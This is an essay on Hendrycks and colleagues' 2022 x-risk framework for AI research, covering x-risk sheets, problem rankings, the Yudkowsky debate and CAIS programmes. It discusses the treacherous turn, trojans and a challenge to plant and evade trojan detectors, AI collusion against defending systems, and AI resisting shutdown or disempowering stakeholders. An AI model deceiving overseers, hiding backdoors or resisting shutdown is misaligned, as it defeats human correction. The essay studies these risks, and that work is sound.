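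In these examples, the boxes are filled in leniently and the prose is more informative. Bird Concept was right that people can fill in the form without much self-criticism, even when they believe in it, but Woodside was also right that a standard form makes the gaps easy to find. The five examples can't show whether the form separates useful work from safetywashing, because Hendrycks and Mazeika chose papers they already thought reduced risk. A better test would be to mix in sheets for ordinary capabilities papers and see whether reviewers could tell the difference.

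The forecasting sheet is also uneven. Its account of how forecasting prevents a catastrophe is as vague as Bird Concept complained, with little more than the claim that leaders with better forecasts could avoid moments that might start a large war. The part on capabilities, at least in the October 2022 revision, is much better. Zou and colleagues tick the box for general goals and concede that better forecasting could make AI systems more powerful. They hope to avoid this by engineering better forecasting systems instead of building better general models. If capabilities externalities are still hard to avoid, they suggest that safety researchers stop working on the problem. They also warn that leaders may treat a 3% chance as zero, or delay a decision while waiting for a reliable forecast.

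Zou and colleagues give a condition for abandoning their own research, which people rarely volunteer on an ethics form, but they name no measurement that would trigger it. In their experiments, they gave the language model T5 ten relevant news articles per question, the sort of engineering they recommend. This raised the smallest version's combined score from 32.4 to 33.5 out of 100, and the largest version's from 32.5 to 40.6. The articles helped the largest model far more, so progress in forecasting may depend on the general capabilities the researchers wanted to leave alone.

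### Who used the sheets

Hendrycks's collaborators kept using the form. *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, an October 2022 paper on predicting people's emotional responses to videos, includes a sheet with a tick for human unreliability. The researchers argue that AI systems which understand emotions could pursue better stand-ins for human values. When asked how the work could do harm, they mention only that it might improve video understanding in general. Elsewhere in the paper they warn of a more serious risk, that predicting emotions could make persuasive media more effective, which is close to the hazard of eroded epistemics. They left this risk out of the answer where a reader would look for it.

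*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper Hendrycks co-wrote on reading and controlling concepts such as honesty inside a model, also has a sheet. All three of these papers came from Hendrycks and his collaborators, so they are not evidence that the practice spread to other groups.

The organizers of a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried to reach more people with prize money. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, their announcement, offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for explaining how a paper relates to existential risk. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies to reduce them. The announcement doesn't mention the sheet, and this condition is stricter in one way, since researchers can complete a sheet without discussing anyone else's arguments.

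The prize also created some of the pressure that Bird Concept feared. The ML Safety Newsletter said it was for papers that discuss how they relate to "the reduction of catastrophic or existential risks from AI", with a deadline of 30 September. Entrants would naturally read this as a request to say that their work reduces risk. The damage was probably limited, because people submitting to a safety workshop were already claiming to work on safety, as Woodside had wanted. There seems to be no public list of winners, so it is hard to judge whether the prize led to careful analysis.

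It is also unclear whether anyone still writes new sheets. The March 2025 revision of *Representation Engineering* keeps its sheet, but a search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no new ones. This is only weak evidence that the practice has ended, since a search can easily miss an appendix.

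## Working through mainstream machine learning, and the Center's first year

Hendrycks wanted to reach far more people than ever filled in an x-risk sheet. In the Alignment Newsletter he wrote that the open problems needed thousands of researchers, and that over a third of the machine learning research community should work on safety. The field was far from that in 2022. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside reported that many researchers rolled their eyes at the subject. Hendrycks and Woodside thought money and warnings would do little to persuade leading researchers, who mostly choose problems they find interesting, so safety researchers would have to offer them interesting problems in a form they already knew how to work on.

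### Benchmarks and microcosms

In machine learning, that form is usually a benchmark, a fixed task with a score that lets anyone try a method and see at once whether it helped. Hendrycks and Woodside point to computer vision, which many researchers treated for decades as applied mathematics, working on geometry and optimization. Much of that theory proved unnecessary for recognizing objects, and the later gains came from large collections of pictures and more computing power. They add that in deep learning, running an experiment is nearly always quicker than working out what the result will be.

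The same history is also discouraging, because new methods regularly replace old ones. Almost nothing that language researchers built before BERT, a Google model from 2018, still mattered four years later. Somebody worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that was still useful in 2022, but they could have built datasets and recruited students, some of whom would have become professors. By this argument, the safety techniques of 2022 may not last either, and recruiting people is the safer choice.

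Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that the recruits work on microcosms, simple present-day problems that share important features with harder ones expected later. A wind tunnel, for example, is simpler than a road but similar enough to help an engineer design a faster racing bicycle. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* treats trojans as a microcosm of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer correct it. Researchers have no real treacherous turn to practise on, but they can plant a trojan in a network and check whether a detector finds it.

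Hendrycks and Mazeika think adding every expected feature of the future problem would make it too hard to study with current methods. But researchers can also simplify too much. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of some gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves around a board.

Starting early also gives people time to find mistakes. The Internet's designers left security out of many early protocols, and engineers have been patching them ever since. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before anyone found the flaw. If a crisis suddenly makes governments want safety measures, Hendrycks and Woodside want the available ones to be simple and to have survived years of scrutiny.

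### Ranking the problems

In the fifth post of the series, Hendrycks and Woodside score 12 research problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika repeat the scores in their paper and say that the product of the three factors should influence a researcher's choice. They don't work out the products, which are in the last column here:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
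|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Better decisions by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
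| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Every problem gets a two or a three for importance, so the ranking depends mostly on the other two columns. Power aversion means training systems not to gain more power than they need. It scores three times as high as adversarial robustness, entirely because it is more neglected. Only a handful of people worked on power aversion, while one paper on adversarial robustness had over 10,000 citations.

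Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against giving neglectedness too much weight, which they say happens because it is often the easiest factor to estimate. They also say the method is meant for an individual choosing what to do next and unsuitable for funders or whole research communities. If everyone left adversarial robustness because it was crowded, it would soon be neglected.

Even neglectedness can be hard to judge. A commenter asked why cooperative AI had the top neglectedness score when Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. The answer depends on how many of those papers count as cooperative AI research. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted agents that are disposed to cooperate, and warned that some research in the area would simply make agents better at games.

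Transparency, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings, came last. Hendrycks and Woodside complained that it had no metrics and had produced nothing solid despite tens of millions of dollars from the US defence research agency DARPA. Their complaint gained some support in December 2026, when Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to building useful partial tools. But some of those tools already help Anthropic monitor its models, so a low score for tractability was a poor reason to abandon the area.

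### Gradual improvement or a complete solution

Some researchers thought the whole approach was misdirected. On 5 June 2022, five days before the list of problems appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *AGI Ruin*. He argued that people must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. He thought weaker systems offer limited practice, since many of the problems will not appear until systems are dangerous, and that a rapid gain in capabilities could break many safeguards at once.

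To illustrate the objection to partial improvements, suppose an AI system chooses plans by the score a second network gives them, and that network badly overrates one plan in 10,000. If the system picked plans at random, it would choose an overrated one 0.01% of the time. But it searches for the highest score, so it will choose an overrated plan if it finds one, and if it examines 100,000 plans, it will almost certainly find one. Cutting the error rate to one in 100,000 reduces the chance to about 63%, and cutting it to one in a million reduces the chance to about 10%. These cuts help, but searching ten times as many plans cancels a tenfold cut in the error rate.

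Commenters on the series raised related doubts. One asked how anyone could be sure that an AI chief executive would not disempower the company's stakeholders to avoid being shut down, since no simulation can include everything the company will face. Another objected that the series dismissed theory, and said people need theory to spot risks that benchmarks miss. Woodside replied that he did not think engineering was bound to fail, but that anyone who did should work on theory despite its poor record in deep learning. The commenter answered that engineering might well help, but that plenty of people already did it and safety would gain more if some of them brought their experience to theory.

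Hendrycks and Woodside's main answer is that defences can improve too. The risk depends on the gap, *o* − *d*, between the ability of an attacking system and that of the systems defending against it, and on how quickly each side improves. In the example with the plans, a second system could search for the network's errors and correct them before the first system exploits them. Similarly, companies pursue profit but rarely hire hitmen to kill their competitors' leaders, because governments watch for such crimes and punish them.

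A commenter objected that the defending systems are also AI systems, so somebody has to align those first. Yudkowsky went further and argued that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as one, even if people tried to play them against each other. Hendrycks and Woodside agree that collusion is a serious concern. They hope that research on honest AI will make it less likely, but they described that research as still in its early stages.

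They also dispute what critics infer from Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. They take the law to mean that goals need continual refinement and protection, and deny that every goal must end in disaster. For example, companies find loopholes in tax codes because the codes consist of precise rules, but criminal courts can use standards such as "reasonable" and "good faith", which a judge interprets case by case. Deep networks can learn such standards, though a far more intelligent defendant could still outwit the judge.

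Their last reply is that perfect safety is unattainable. Even RSA, a cipher that much of the Internet relies on, has not been proven unbreakable. Extinction either happens or doesn't, but its probability can be anywhere between zero and one, and lowering it is worthwhile. Hendrycks has kept to this view. In his later textbook, the AI Safety Book, the conclusion to the discussion of complex systems rejects the idea that safety is a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all.

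This is a weak reply to Yudkowsky because he had not asked for perfection. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He complained that nobody had a method that met even this standard, and that progress on existing models would not lead to one.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written the 2021 paper on unsolved problems, later took a position between the two. In *complex systems are hard to control*, he argued that engineers' usual concerns, such as redundancy and rare failures, are useful but incomplete, because neural networks are complex adaptive systems and are hard to control in new ways. Hendrycks and Woodside also regard networks as complex systems, and conclude that researchers must experiment because nobody can predict all the failures from theory. This argument is convincing only if the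 failures appear in experiments that people survive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika concede two points in favor of abstract work. First, if a new paradigm replaces deep learning, much of what researchers learned from experiments will lose its value, though the improvement in safety culture will remain. Second, philosophical work can clarify goals and reveal future failure modes. The second point matters more than they suggest, because theorists described the treacherous turn before anyone could study trojans as a microcosm of it.

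Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that safety researchers pursue a portfolio of approaches, like an investor's. A commenter pointed out that investors diversify to reduce variance, often accepting a lower expected return, whereas safety researchers should minimize the chance of catastrophe. Diversifying still makes sense for that goal if each extra person in an area adds less than the last, but the commenter doubted that a field as small as safety had reached that point.

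### The Center's programmes

CAIS began putting the strategy into practice in 2022, with considerable funding. FTX paid it $6.5 million between May and September, and the foundation Open Philanthropy granted it about $5.2 million in November, the month FTX collapsed. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a court to make CAIS hand over records of the FTX payments, as part of an effort to recover money for the exchange's creditors.

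The teaching drew most clearly on the paper's ideas. Hendrycks created an online course, Intro to ML Safety, which CAIS announced in August 2022. It began with risk analysis, including hazards and Leveson's model of accidents, then turned to robustness and monitoring. An engineer in the oil and gas industry with experience of safety work reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* and found this framework especially valuable. But the engineer criticized how the course described risk and applied Leveson's model, and questioned how well the robustness techniques would scale.

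The course's technical divisions are older than the paper. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorted the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the reduction of deployment hazards. Hendrycks assigned the 2022 posts on complex systems and capabilities externalities as reading in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

Woodside ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022. The nine-week programme taught undergraduates machine learning and then safety, and paid participants a $4,500 stipend. Its link to the framework is fairly direct, because it fits the plan to recruit people early and used the course material.

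Mazeika helped organize the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2022 with $50,000 in prizes. Some entrants built detectors to tell networks with trojans from clean ones, and others tried to create trojans that detectors would miss. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this kind of contest, with a measurable goal and an active opponent. They also write in their paper that hidden behaviour in advanced AI may be very different from trojans that people have planted, and the competition could not settle that doubt.

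Some of the research also followed from the list of problems. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that they were developing ways to measure and penalize power-seeking. In April 2023 Hendrycks and his collaborators released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that records how often an agent deceives, harms or gains power over other characters. It is a microcosm in their sense, because the games are simple but the choices resemble ones that might matter later.

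Two other programmes fit the framework but do not obviously derive from it. From January to August 2023, CAIS hosted about a dozen philosophers in San Francisco. One of them, Elliott Thornley, studied how to design agents that do not resist being shut down, and used theorems to show why this is difficult. Such work fits the paper's concession to philosophy better than its case for benchmarks. CAIS also gave safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100 processors. Hendrycks and Woodside had complained that academics lacked the computing power to study robustness in large systems, but any organization that wanted more safety research might have offered such a cluster.

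### From researchers to the public

In 2023 CAIS began to address a much wider audience. Hendrycks's February talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023), began with automation and inequality, persuasive AI, weapons and malicious users. On 30 May CAIS published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

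Three weeks later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside released *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It replaced the eight speculative hazards with four sources of danger: malicious use, a race between companies or countries, accidents in organizations, and rogue AI. Safety culture and competition, which had been systemic factors in 2022, were now main subjects. The paper still included technical problems for researchers to work on, but many of its recommendations, such as legal liability for developers, were for governments and companies.

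The Center's political arm then co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

CAIS continued to make benchmarks, but its best-known one measures capabilities. In January 2025, CAIS and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The test helps the public and governments follow AI progress. It also gives developers a prominent target, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued in 2022 that a good benchmark spurs large research efforts.

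In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they want governments to use this threat as a deterrent. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had said that no single system should become far more powerful than all the others, and had looked to AI researchers to design the counterweights. By 2025 Hendrycks wanted the great powers to take on much of that task.
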